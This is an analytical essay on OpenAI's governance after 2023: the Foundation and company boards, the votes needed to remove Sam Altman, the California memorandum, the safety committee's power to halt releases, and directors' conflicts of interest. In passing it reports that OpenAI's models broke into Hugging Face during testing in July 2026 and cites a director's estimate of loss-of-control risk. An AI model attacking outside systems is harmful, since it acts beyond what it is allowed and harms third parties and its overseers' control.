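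Taken at face value, these results favor the third view for the moment, since OpenAI has not yet gone public and Altman was 30 when he helped to found it. But the results measure what is good for shareholders, which is only part of what OpenAI's directors have to consider. Share prices at Fahlenbrach's founder-led companies were more volatile, at about 50 percent a year against 38 percent for the others. An investor can tolerate this by owning a hundred such companies, because gains on some offset losses on others. The public cannot spread the risk that one of a few frontier labs makes a catastrophic mistake.

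### Wide discretion and a secure job

The third view depends on inferring that a chief executive who needs wide discretion must also be hard to remove, but she can have that discretion without being hard to remove. Goshen and Hamdani describe a founder who works for a salary and whom investors can fire at will, and observe that she still makes the day-to-day decisions while she has the job. The power to dismiss a chief executive does not give a board the power to choose the next model's design or negotiate the next data-center lease.

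They do think the threat of dismissal has a drawback. A founder who may be gone next year will be reluctant to start a project that needs five, and her partners may be reluctant to join it. I think this is the best argument for the step, but its strength depends on what the board can fire her for and what procedure it must follow. Goshen and Hamdani mention a middle course in which investors may dismiss the founder only for cause, meaning serious misconduct or failure, and give her some stock options.

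If OpenAI had required cause to remove its chief executive in 2023, the directors could still have acted, since lying to the board would normally count as cause. They would have had to set out their evidence, which might have spared them the vague announcement that persuaded few people. But their complaint was that they could not rely on what Altman told them. A chief executive who controls what the directors know also has some control over what they can prove, so a strict standard of proof would reward the behavior they were worried about. Requiring the board to give written reasons and hear the chief executive's reply would address the problem of vague grounds with less risk of protecting a chief executive who misleads the board.

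The 2023 removal is also a strange example of the danger Goshen and Hamdani had in mind. They wanted to protect founders from investors who lose faith in a plan halfway through. OpenAI's investors had not lost faith, and Microsoft helped bring Altman back. The directors who dismissed him complained mainly about his honesty and his resistance to oversight. In Goshen and Hamdani's terms, that is a worry about agency costs, which are why investors want the power to dismiss a founder.

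Steve Jobs is a better example for the third view. In 1985 Apple's board sided with its chief executive against Jobs's plan for selling more Macintosh Office products, and Jobs had to leave the company he had cofounded. That dispute really was about strategy. Many people now think the board made a terrible mistake, although Jobs's later success does not prove that his 1985 plan would have worked.

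A company whose partners rely on one person is vulnerable whatever its board does, because he might fall ill, resign or lose interest. Companies usually deal with this by developing possible successors and making sure that partners know several senior people. Making the chief executive harder to remove increases this reliance, because it gives everyone less reason to prepare for his absence. The fourth premise is also partly circular. OpenAI nearly collapsed in 2023 because its employees and its largest investor did not accept the board's decision. The more firmly people believe that a company cannot survive without its leader, the more damage his removal will do, and that damage then seems to confirm their belief.

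### OpenAI's growth and its rivals'

Defenders of a strong chief executive can point out that OpenAI has flourished since Altman returned. Its valuation grew more than thirtyfold in about three years, and investors probably would not have put up that much money while the leadership was in doubt. Altman has been very good at raising capital, whatever one thinks of his candor.

But we can't compare OpenAI with a version of itself run by Murati or Shear, so the nearest comparison is with its competitors. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Anthropic was worth $965 billion in May 2026, slightly more than OpenAI, and might go public at above $2 trillion. It grew this fast even though a trust with no financial interest in the company had the right to elect a growing share of its directors, so that power evidently did not deter investors.

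This counts against the claim that a frontier lab must have a leader whom nobody can remove, but not against strong leaders as such, because Anthropic's founders also stayed in charge throughout and nobody has tried to dismiss them. Google is a better test. Its founders hold shares with extra votes, but they handed the running of the company to Sundar Pichai, a career manager whom they could have replaced. Under him, Google built some of the best AI models in the world. However, Google had a very profitable search business, so it never depended on one person's talent for fundraising the way OpenAI did.

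The rise in valuations therefore shows mainly that investors wanted to own frontier labs. OpenAI's growth doesn't show whether Altman was indispensable or was one of several people who could have led a company with the most popular product in a booming industry.

### Votes at Meta and Anthropic, influence at OpenAI

On paper, Altman is one of the weakest founders in the technology industry. He holds no direct equity in OpenAI. He confirmed this in a Vanity Fair interview published in October 2026, saying he had only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old Y Combinator investment (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). He also has no super-voting shares, and since regaining a board seat in March 2024 he has been one director among several.

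Altman now regrets turning down OpenAI stock. He told Vanity Fair that having no equity had become a "big trust-destroying thing" because most people don't think that way. Goshen and Hamdani would see another reason to regret it. They defend an arrangement in which investors let a founder keep control because she has much of her own fortune in the company and will lose money with them if she is wrong, and they want the law to preserve this link between control and ownership. Altman has the influence of a controlling founder without the stake that is supposed to discipline it, although he also has less to gain directly from putting OpenAI's share price ahead of its mission.

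When the interviewer asked Altman whether he did the job for power, he replied that this "would be closer to true". He explained that he wanted the most interesting and impactful work in the world, and to leave a mark. His answer fits badly with Goshen and Hamdani's theory. They assume that founders do not value control for its own sake, and they distinguish a vision that benefits every shareholder from the pride, fame or political power that only the founder enjoys. A CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025), describes the danger that a founder may pursue a costly and fanciful vision that increases his personal impact but exposes the company to too much risk.

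Mark Zuckerberg's position at Meta is much simpler. His super-voting shares give him a majority of the votes, so he can choose the directors and could replace a board that dismissed him. Investors knew this when they bought their shares, and could pay less for them if they disliked it.

Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing provides for a single Class F share, owned jointly by its seven founders. Lichtenberg reports that this share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on almost all shareholder decisions, however many new shares Anthropic issues. By his figures, the founders together own about a tenth of the company. Each has promised to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would leave the founders with roughly 2 percent of the company and the same 50.1 percent of the votes. Cremers and colleagues found that a widening gap between ownership and voting power was associated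 with falling valuations.

But the founders cannot use the Class F share to choose most of the directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board through another single share, Class T, which gives its trustees no financial stake. The founders' votes fill the remaining seats. So the trust's directors could, in principle, outvote the others and dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and the founders could not use their 50.1 percent to replace those directors.

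The founders' control also has formal limits. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among the public shareholders, and the share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust has no expiry date. It is unclear whether its trustees would stand up to the founders, and Anthropic's arrangement has never faced a test like the one OpenAI's failed. Kahn notes that one trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left the trust in August 2026 to become an Anthropic executive.

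Altman's power comes from other people's belief in him. The law review article *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (2023) uses the term "superstar" for chief executives whom people regard as uniquely valuable to their companies. According to the article, they have significant power over their boards even when shareholders are powerful, and this power does not depend on any formal say over who becomes a director. That fairly describes Altman in November 2023, when four directors voted to remove him but the people who believed in him got him reinstated.

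Altman's influence is less secure than Zuckerberg's voting power because it lasts only while people believe in him, whereas a founder keeps his votes even when he becomes unpopular. If OpenAI's employees and investors decided that Altman had become a liability, he could lose his position in a week, with no shares to protect him. But his influence is also harder to limit. Shareholders can negotiate over extra votes, put a price on them or give them an expiry date, as Bebchuk and Kastiel proposed, but no contract can make a chief executive's reputation expire.

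Courts also find influence harder to assess than voting control. When a controlling shareholder does business with the company, judges in Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, may examine whether the price and process were fair. They review ordinary business decisions much less strictly, presuming that the directors acted properly. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, Delaware's courts have been inconsistent about founders who have great influence but no voting majority, sometimes deferring to them and sometimes stretching the definition of control to apply the stricter test. The choice of test could matter a good deal for a chief executive like Altman, who has invested in many other companies.

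## What the two boards can legally do today

In November 2023, one board controlled both the nonprofit and its business, and it could dismiss Altman with a single vote. Since 28 October 2025, there have been two boards. The OpenAI Foundation's directors choose the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, and the company's directors choose its chief executive. Foundation directors can now vote directly on Altman's job only if they also sit on the company's board, as most do.

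### From the Foundation's shares to Altman's job

The Foundation controls the company through Class N common stock, a special class of shares that only it holds. These shares are separate from the ordinary shares in its 26 percent stake. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell that entire stake and still control the company's board. New investors also can't weaken this control just by buying ordinary shares.

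Control passes down in four steps:

1. The Foundation has no shareholders, so nobody outside it elects its directors. Under its 2016 bylaws, as The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* explained, a majority of the directors could add new members as well as remove existing ones.
2. As the only holder of Class N stock, the Foundation appoints every director of the company.
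3. The company's directors hire and supervise the chief executive, and can dismiss him.
4. The chief executive runs the company, but the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can overrule him on safety.

OpenAI put nearly the same people on both boards partly to avoid "fragmented governance", according to its page *Our structure*. This worry is reasonable, since two boards with different members might fight for months over the company's direction.

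### What California and Delaware required

California's conditions for the recapitalization are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware's are in a statement of no objection, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the main ones. The two states' terms are very similar. None of the California memorandum's 28 numbered paragraphs mentions the chief executive. The memorandum protects the Foundation's power to choose the people who supervise Altman and leaves decisions about him to those people.

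Paragraph 2 gives the Foundation's board the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors, but only "the power and authority" to remove them. Delaware's terms draw the same distinction. Shareholders can also remove directors under the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding document. Not For Private Gain found that this takes a two-thirds vote, and that shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* mistakenly described the powers to appoint and remove directors as both belonging to the Foundation alone.

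The shareholders' power is limited. The company's board now has nine voting members, so a third of the board is three. The Foundation can also vote its ordinary shares. If these still carried 26 percent of the votes and the Foundation opposed a removal, about nine in ten of the remaining votes would have to favor it. Only the Foundation can appoint directors, so shareholders who removed one could not choose the replacement.

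Paragraph 8 requires the company's directors to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues", instead of balancing it against shareholders' interests. If delaying a model by a month would cost shareholders a billion dollars, the directors have to ignore that loss. But directors who want to release the model can probably still argue that a delay would hurt the mission, for instance by letting a less careful rival get ahead.

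The memorandum does not define "safety and security", except to include everything the SSC does in its official role. Not For Private Gain called it unfortunate that the rule does not explicitly cover other possible conflicts between money and mission, such as lobbying. It is also unclear whether dismissing a chief executive would count. If the directors fired Altman for misleading them about a safety review, they could reasonably treat the dismissal as a safety matter and disregard its effect on the share price. If they fired him for a more general habit of telling different people different things, they might have to consider what shareholders would lose.

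Under paragraph 5, the Foundation's directors have a simpler duty, which is to support the mission in everything they do for the Foundation. A director who sits on both boards could therefore have to disregard investors' losses when voting on Altman's future at a Foundation meeting, but weigh them when voting on the same question at a company meeting. Paragraph 21 requires these directors to take annual training on their duties. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so a company employee helps teach directors their duties to the nonprofit.

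Both states also wanted some Foundation directors to have no seat on the company's board. Paragraph 10 requires this of the SSC's chair, Zico Kolter. He can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as an observer. He also receives the information the company's directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive about AI safety and security. Altman would find it harder to withhold information from Kolter than from the 2023 directors, at least about anything that reaches the company's board.

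Within a year, the Foundation had to have a second director who did not serve on the company's board, but the two states worded this requirement differently. Delaware required at least two such directors, including Kolter. Paragraph 14 of the California memorandum requires at least one "current" Foundation director besides Kolter to serve only on the Foundation's board. This could mean that someone already on both boards had to give up a company seat, and OpenAI originally described a director who would "transition" to the Foundation's board alone.

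Stokel-Walker reports that OpenAI instead added a new Foundation director in September 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. His appointment clearly meets Delaware's condition, and it meets California's if "current" means current at the deadline. Either way, none of the overlapping directors had to leave the company's board.

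Other paragraphs require OpenAI to keep the states informed. The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change in who controls the company, a change to the company's mission, an amendment that materially reduces the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company executives must be available to meet it every quarter. The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

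Replacing directors and dismissing the chief executive are not on the list of four, so the Foundation could do either without telling California first. This would help directors who wanted to act quickly. It also means the state would probably learn of a leadership fight at the same time as everyone else.

Paragraph 13 requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research and access to models that it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two cannot agree on what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. In 2023 the directors had to rely on what Altman and a few unhappy executives told them. The Foundation's directors could now ask for engineers to check such claims, though there is little sign so far that they have.

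### How these powers could change

Paragraph 7 protects the Foundation from losing control without its consent. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or its governance guidelines, or to sell itself or its material assets. It also needs that approval to issue more Class N stock, to create most other kinds of shares that can vote on directors, or to amend its certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder.

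As an exception, the company can issue Class B shares in an acquisition without asking the Foundation. This exception would make little sense unless Class B shares carried some vote over directors, probably the shareholders' vote to remove them. If so, a large acquisition paid for in Class B shares could reduce the Foundation's share of that vote, but not its sole power to appoint directors.

The Foundation could still give up its control. Its powers last only as long as it holds the Class N stock, and under paragraph 2 the Foundation's board decides whether to give up that stock. The directors would have to justify the decision by the mission. California's attorney general would presumably receive 21 days' notice, which allows time to object or go to court, but the memorandum doesn't include a right to veto the change. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board,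 so mostly the same people would be requesting the Foundation's approval and granting it.

A stock-market listing is the most likely occasion for such a change, because companies usually rewrite their certificates when they go public. In June, Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI had confidentially filed for a listing but had not decided when to go ahead. In September, Not For Private Gain asked the company to confirm that the Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights would survive. Nothing in the memorandum ends them at a listing, and OpenAI cannot terminate the memorandum without California's written consent. The powers should therefore survive unless the Foundation agrees to reduce them.

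The SSC's powers have a weaker basis than the Class N shares. The committee gets its powers from a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed on 15 September 2024 and from a contract between the Foundation and the company. A board can normally amend its own resolutions. The memorandum commits OpenAI to keeping the committee's power to halt releases, but it also allows "material changes" to the committee's authority if the Foundation gives the attorney general advance notice. It sets no minimum notice period.

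### Who can stop a model's release

OpenAI decides whether a model is safe enough to release under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models. As Stokel-Walker describes it, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone designated in his place, then decides, though the SSC can intervene.

Paragraph 11 of the memorandum lets the committee require extra safeguards or halt a release even if the model falls within the company's own risk limits. The committee does not have to show that Altman broke a rule or that the advisory group made a mistake. This is the clearest case in which directors can overrule Altman without deciding whether to fire him.

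It is less clear whether a release can go ahead if the committee does nothing. Under paragraph 9, the committee is to have an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, which suggests that a release needs its consent. In the procedure that Stokel-Walker describes, the chief executive decides and the committee may step in, which suggests that it doesn't. If consent isn't required, the committee's part-time members must notice problems themselves, rather than have managers bring each decision to them and explain it. The contract should settle the question, but OpenAI hasn't published it or the 2024 resolution.

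The memorandum covers "model development and deployment", so the committee's oversight begins well before a release. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, so a power to stop releases would not have prevented it. A power to require safeguards at that stage might have, if the committee had known about the earlier warning signs.

OpenAI wrote its current Preparedness Framework in April 2025, before the recapitalization. In August 2026 the company promised to update it. Not For Private Gain complained the next month that the framework still did not reflect the division into two organizations or the committee's power to stop a deployment. OpenAI had also published a second policy in May 2026, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, and with European rules.

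OpenAI can face penalties under SB 53 for breaking the second policy, but that policy is narrower. It applies mostly to models that OpenAI releases to outsiders and, according to Not For Private Gain, leaves out the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. A chief executive who ignored the advisory group might therefore violate OpenAI's broader policy without breaking the state law. In that case, the SSC would be the main formal obstacle.

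In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett said the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee. He thought the committee's value would depend on who sat on it, how active they were and how they were connected to OpenAI. The memorandum names only the chair, though OpenAI had earlier listed four members. Because the committee is part of the Foundation's board, a majority of that board could probably replace them.

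### Counting the votes to remove Altman

The Foundation's board has eleven members, if nobody has left since September. OpenAI lists eight: Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman and Altman. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July 2026, and Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September. The company's board has nine voting members, who are the same people except for Kolter and Christiano. Altman is the only employee among the nine.

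Altman is a Foundation director, a company director and the chief executive. Losing either board seat would not remove him as chief executive. After his return in 2023, he ran OpenAI for more than three months without being a director.

Dismissing the chief executive became harder during the recapitalization. Drecksler (2026), in *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025*, reports that the company's October 2025 bylaws require the votes of two-thirds of its non-employee directors. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. The change came to light in May 2026 through court documents that included an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor. Musk's lawyers had hired Schizer as an expert on nonprofit governance. According to Piedmont Exedra, he told the jury that a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission.

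To reach two-thirds, six of the eight non-employee directors would have to vote against Altman, so any three of them could block his removal.

According to Drecksler, when the company had seven voting directors, six of them non-employees, Schizer calculated that Altman needed only two allies to stay. But if two of the six supported him, the other four would be exactly two-thirds, which should be enough to dismiss him. Schizer may have counted two-thirds of all seven voting directors, which comes to five votes, or the bylaws may require more than two-thirds. Dismissing him today would probably still take six votes, because six is two-thirds of all nine voting directors and also the smallest whole number above two-thirds of eight.

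The Foundation's directors can get around the two-thirds rule by changing who sits on the company's board. Suppose Kolter, Christiano and four of the overlapping directors want Altman to go, while the other four non-employee directors want to keep him. The vote on the company's board would be four to four, two short of the six needed to dismiss him. But Altman's opponents would have six of the eleven votes on the Foundation's board, so they could use the Class N shares to replace two of his supporters on the company's board with people who agree with them. The new board could then dismiss him by six votes to two.

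The table compares these votes with the one in 2023, assuming that every director votes and that the Foundation still decides by simple majority, as its 2016 bylaws allowed.

| Decision | Who votes | Votes needed | Allies Altman needs to block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissing him in November 2023 | The nonprofit's six directors | 4 | 2 |
| Dismissing him as chief executive today | The company's eight non-employee directors | 6 | 3 |
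| Replacing company directors, including Altman | The Foundation's eleven directors | 6 | 5 |
| Removing him from the Foundation's board | The Foundation's eleven directors | 6 | 5 |

By this count, removing Altman through the Foundation is easier than it was in 2023. His opponents then needed four of his five fellow directors, and one of the five was Brockman, his closest ally. Now they would need six of ten, and none of the ten works for him. Even with Kolter and Christiano, at least four of the six votes would have to come from people who also sit on the company's board.

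This route is also slower and more public. In 2023 four directors dismissed Altman by signing a piece of paper. In the example above, his opponents would need to find two people willing to join the company's board during a fight, appoint them, and hold another vote. Replacing the first director would reveal the plan, and Altman's supporters could start organizing before he lost his job. If six overlapping directors agreed, they could dismiss him directly, but more people would have to keep the secret than in 2023.

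Some of the assumptions behind these numbers could be wrong. OpenAI has changed the nonprofit's bylaws since 2016, and if the Foundation now has a two-thirds rule of its own, Altman's opponents would need eight of its eleven directors. It is also unclear whether Altman could vote on replacing the company's directors when his own job was the reason. If he could not, his opponents would still need six votes under a rule that required a majority of the whole board, but perhaps fewer under one that counted only the directors taking part.

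It is also uncertain how firmly the two-thirds rule protects Altman at the company. Delaware companies often let their directors amend the bylaws by a simple majority. If OpenAI's certificate does this, five of the company's nine directors might be able to repeal the rule and then dismiss him. Companies that adopt such rules often prevent this by requiring the same two-thirds vote to change them. The directors might also be able to suspend Altman, or give most of his duties to someone else, by a simple majority. All of this depends on the exact text of the bylaws, and lawyers would probably argue about it while the company was in turmoil.

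### The critics' objections and the earlier plans

Critics of the October 2025 settlement objected most loudly to the directors who sit on both boards. "There's a bazillion conflicts of interest here," Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told CalMatters. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, thought the safety committee needed more independence to work well. The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but it lets the company's board decide who qualifies.

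Another complaint is that the nonprofit gave up powers. Not For Private Gain explains that the old structure put the mission ahead of profit in every decision, while the new one puts it first only in decisions about safety and security. OpenAI had also promised that the nonprofit alone would govern artificial general intelligence once the company built it. The Foundation now has no special right over that technology beyond its safety powers and its right to choose directors.

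The two states required the company to adopt the OpenAI Charter, the 2018 statement of principles in which OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. But Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI did not write this promise into the company's certificate, where it would have been legally binding.

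The best reply to these complaints is that the plan OpenAI announced in December 2024 and later abandoned would have left the nonprofit much weaker, as a minority shareholder running charitable projects in health care, education and science. In May 2025, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. Not For Private Gain warned that even with the nonprofit in control, the new company's directors would have no overriding duty to the mission unless OpenAI wrote one into the certificate. The final terms included that duty for safety and security matters.

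Since November 2023, the nonprofit's directors have lost their direct vote on Altman's job and their authority over ordinary business decisions. They can still remove him indirectly by simple majority, if the 2016 voting rule still applies, and the states now back their power to stop a release.

The Class N shares could also protect Altman. Not For Private Gain notes that if most of the Foundation's directors were loyal mainly to the company, the shares would mainly strengthen those directors against large investors such as Microsoft. It cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to defend against hostile bids. Musk was trying to buy control of OpenAI at the time. The newspaper observed that companies often use such rights to "entrench the power of founders". If shareholders turned against Altman while the Foundation still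 supported him, they could remove at most three of the company's nine directors in a year, and the Foundation could fill all three seats with people who wanted him to stay.

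## How independent the board is and what it has done

Six of the Foundation's eleven directors could probably force Altman out. Whether they would depends partly on how they got their seats and what ties they have to him, and the best evidence is how they have treated him so far.

### How the present directors got their seats

When the 2023 directors agreed to take Altman back, they had to negotiate their replacements with his side. According to press accounts from that week, investors had drawn up a list of candidates that included Taylor, and Microsoft tried to get a seat. Brian Chesky of Airbnb, who was helping Altman plan his return, was also under discussion. At the trial, Musk's lawyer questioned Altman about wanting Nadella to approve the new board. Neither Microsoft nor Altman got a seat, and D'Angelo kept his. But Altman and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, both seem to have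 had a say in who would supervise him.

Since then the directors have chosen their own colleagues. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the board had elected three new members and that Altman would rejoin it. Many nonprofits properly fill their boards this way, but it means that every later director was chosen by a board that began with three people Altman had accepted. Outsiders have limited the directors' choice only once, when California and Delaware required a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board.

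| Director | Known for | Joined | Seat today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora | Before the 2023 removal | Both boards |
| Bret Taylor | Runs the AI company Sierra | November 2023 | Both boards, as chair |
| Lawrence Summers | Former Treasury secretary | November 2023 | None |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | Returned March 2024 | Both boards |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former head of the Gates Foundation | March 2024 | Both boards |
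| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | March 2024 | Both boards |
| Fidji Simo | Ran Instacart when she joined | March 2024 | None |
| Paul Nakasone | Former head of the National Security Agency | June 2024 | Both boards |
| Zico Kolter | Computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon | August 2024 | Foundation only |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | January 2025 | Both boards |
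| David Vélez | Founded and runs the digital bank Nubank | July 2026 | Both boards |
| Robin Vince | Runs the custody bank BNY | July 2026 | Both boards |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher | September 2026 | Foundation only |

These directors have long careers and reputations of their own, and they do not look like a chief executive's friends and employees. But only Kolter and Christiano do AI safety research for a living. They are the two directors best able to judge a technical claim about safety, but they sit only on the Foundation's board, so they cannot vote directly on Altman's job.

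OpenAI announced the appointments of Vélez and Vince on 21 July 2026, the same day it disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Taylor praised their record of using technology in finance and said their experience would matter as OpenAI served more businesses and people. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, took the choice as a sign that OpenAI was preparing for a stock-market listing, perhaps in 2027. Not For Private Gain objected that both men's companies are OpenAI customers significant enough for OpenAI to profile on its website.

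Christiano, by contrast, led OpenAI's research on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021, and later founded a research nonprofit. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he joins both the board and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). He also remains a senior adviser at the US government's center for AI standards, where he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of models.

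In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at roughly 4 percent in the next year and 15 percent in the next three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He was joining because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". He said his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, but that he was encouraged by how seriously the other directors and the company's leaders took the problem.

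The *OpenAI Report Card* says the appointment looks more like a public-relations move than proactive governance, because it came six weeks before the states' deadline and during an uproar over safety. Taylor said Christiano's expertise would strengthen the board's oversight. The critics may be right about the timing, but directors who only wanted to meet the deadline could have chosen someone much less outspoken.

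### What nine shared directors do to oversight

If the company's board approved a plan to train a larger model and the Foundation's board reviewed it the following week, nine of the eleven reviewers would already have taken part in the first decision. To reject the plan, they would have to conclude that they had been wrong, or that their duty to the nonprofit required a different answer from the one they gave as company directors, and people rarely do either.

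Separate staff could help by preparing the Foundation's case independently of the company, but the Foundation has been slow to hire them. It announced a search for an executive director in March 2026 and had named nobody by mid-year, according to Inside Philanthropy (2026), although it had found a chief financial officer and a director of operations. Not For Private Gain also wants to know whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers.

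Taylor's trial testimony suggests he does not see the Foundation mainly as a supervisor. When asked whether it employed anyone to do AI safety research, he said the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain, which quotes the exchange, concedes that the nonprofit's job is not to do safety research itself. But Taylor, the nonprofit's chairman, did not mention that its job includes overseeing the people who do.

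OpenAI argues that sharing directors between the Foundation and the company prevents fragmented governance, and this argument is stronger than critics allow. The 2023 board's main complaint was that it didn't know what was going on. Directors who sit on the company's board routinely see its budgets and product plans, while a wholly separate Foundation board might depend on whatever Altman chose to pass on. Kolter and Christiano attend the company's meetings without sharing responsibility for its decisions, which is a reasonable compromise, but only the two of them have this role.

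### The WilmerHale inquiry

Altman had agreed to an inquiry into his conduct as part of the deal for his return. On 8 December 2023, three weeks after his dismissal, a special committee of the interim board hired the law firm WilmerHale. By OpenAI's account, the lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors, their advisers and OpenAI executives. They investigated the complaints the old board had received and other issues they found themselves.

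In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings. The lawyers attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

This endorsement was weaker than it sounded. Very little that a chief executive does *mandates* removal, and a board may reasonably dismiss someone it could also have kept. The finding about discretion is just as limited, because OpenAI's 2016 bylaws let the board dismiss an officer without cause. The directors could have acted within their discretion and still have been badly mistaken.

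The old directors' central charge was that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. WilmerHale concluded that their announcement of 17 November accurately set out their decision and their reasons, so they did believe the charge. OpenAI published nothing on whether they were right. Nearly all the specific criticism in the summary concerns how hurriedly they dismissed him.

The public has never seen a fuller account. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had released no written report of the investigation, although many employees and executives had expected one. Altman recalled that the new directors had received oral briefings on the details, but someone involved disputed this. If he was mistaken, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Simo may have begun supervising him without learning what the most thorough investigation of him had found.

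OpenAI could have said whether the lawyers thought Altman had misled the board while still protecting the witnesses they interviewed. A company has good reasons to keep such interviews private, especially when the witnesses still work for the man they discussed.

OpenAI answered such doubts by saying that the directors knew the findings and had confidence in Altman. "We have unanimously concluded that Sam and Greg are the right leaders for OpenAI," Taylor said, referring to Altman and Brockman. D'Angelo, who was still on the board, agreed. He had heard the accusations in 2023 and found them serious enough to vote for dismissal, so his agreement carries more weight than that of directors who had just arrived.

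However, the special committee was asking the board to endorse its predecessors' November decision to reinstate Altman, who was already back at work. To reject him in March, the directors would have had to fire him again, less than four months after his first dismissal had nearly destroyed the company. The inquiry may well have been honest and thorough, but it could hardly have ended in his removal unless the lawyers had found something very serious.

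### Contracts with companies that directors own or run

Altman has invested in many companies that do business with OpenAI. The *OpenAI Report Card* puts these personal stakes at more than $2 billion, spread over roughly nine companies. It draws on evidence from the Musk trial and singles out three relationships:

- Cerebras makes AI chips. About two months after the California memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all hold equity in Cerebras.
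- Helion Energy hopes to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion in it, and OpenAI has been negotiating to buy its power.
- Sierra, the company Taylor runs, is an OpenAI "Frontier Partner". The critics give no sum for this relationship.

The *Report Card* describes these as a pattern of self-dealing, in which people use their position in an organization for their own profit. The sums don't prove that, because OpenAI needs enormous amounts of computing power and electricity and might have signed the same contract with Cerebras even if nobody at OpenAI had owned a share. To find out, one would have to ask who negotiated the price and who approved it.

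Directors with a stake in a contract normally recuse themselves from the discussion and the vote. Altman and D'Angelo could easily have done this with the Cerebras contract, since OpenAI probably had seven directors when it signed and five would have remained. The *Report Card* does not mention whether they did, and OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy. The states also required OpenAI to have three committees made up entirely of independent directors, including one for audit and risk, which would be a natural place to review such contracts. Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that the committees exist.

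OpenAI's general reply is that it strengthened its conflict policy in March 2024, when Altman rejoined the board. Its web page about its structure also describes every director except Altman as independent, including Taylor and D'Angelo. Musk's lawyer questioned Altman about conflicts of interest and circular deals, in which an investor's money comes back to it as payment for its products. The reporter Rachael Myrow pointed out that such deals are common in Silicon Valley and that Musk makes them too (NPR's *Sam Altman's testimony begins in Musk trial* (2026)).

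That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks Altman is unusually greedy. It is less reassuring about the board, because Altman lacks the stake in his own company that most founders have. If OpenAI overpaid for Helion's electricity, he would gain as a Helion investor and have no OpenAI shares to lose value. OpenAI's directors therefore have more reason than most to check these contracts and to show that they did.

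The directors' own ties might also affect whether they would remove Altman. Vélez and Vince would probably risk little as customers by voting against him, because Nubank and BNY could keep buying OpenAI's models whoever ran it. Taylor's tie is more awkward because a chairman would usually lead any attempt to replace a chief executive, and his other company has a partnership with OpenAI. D'Angelo, the only remaining director who has voted to dismiss Altman, now shares an investment with him in one of OpenAI's suppliers. These ties don't show that either man would protect Altman, but they do give both men interests to consider besides OpenAI's mission.

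### The safety committee before and after the Hugging Face attack

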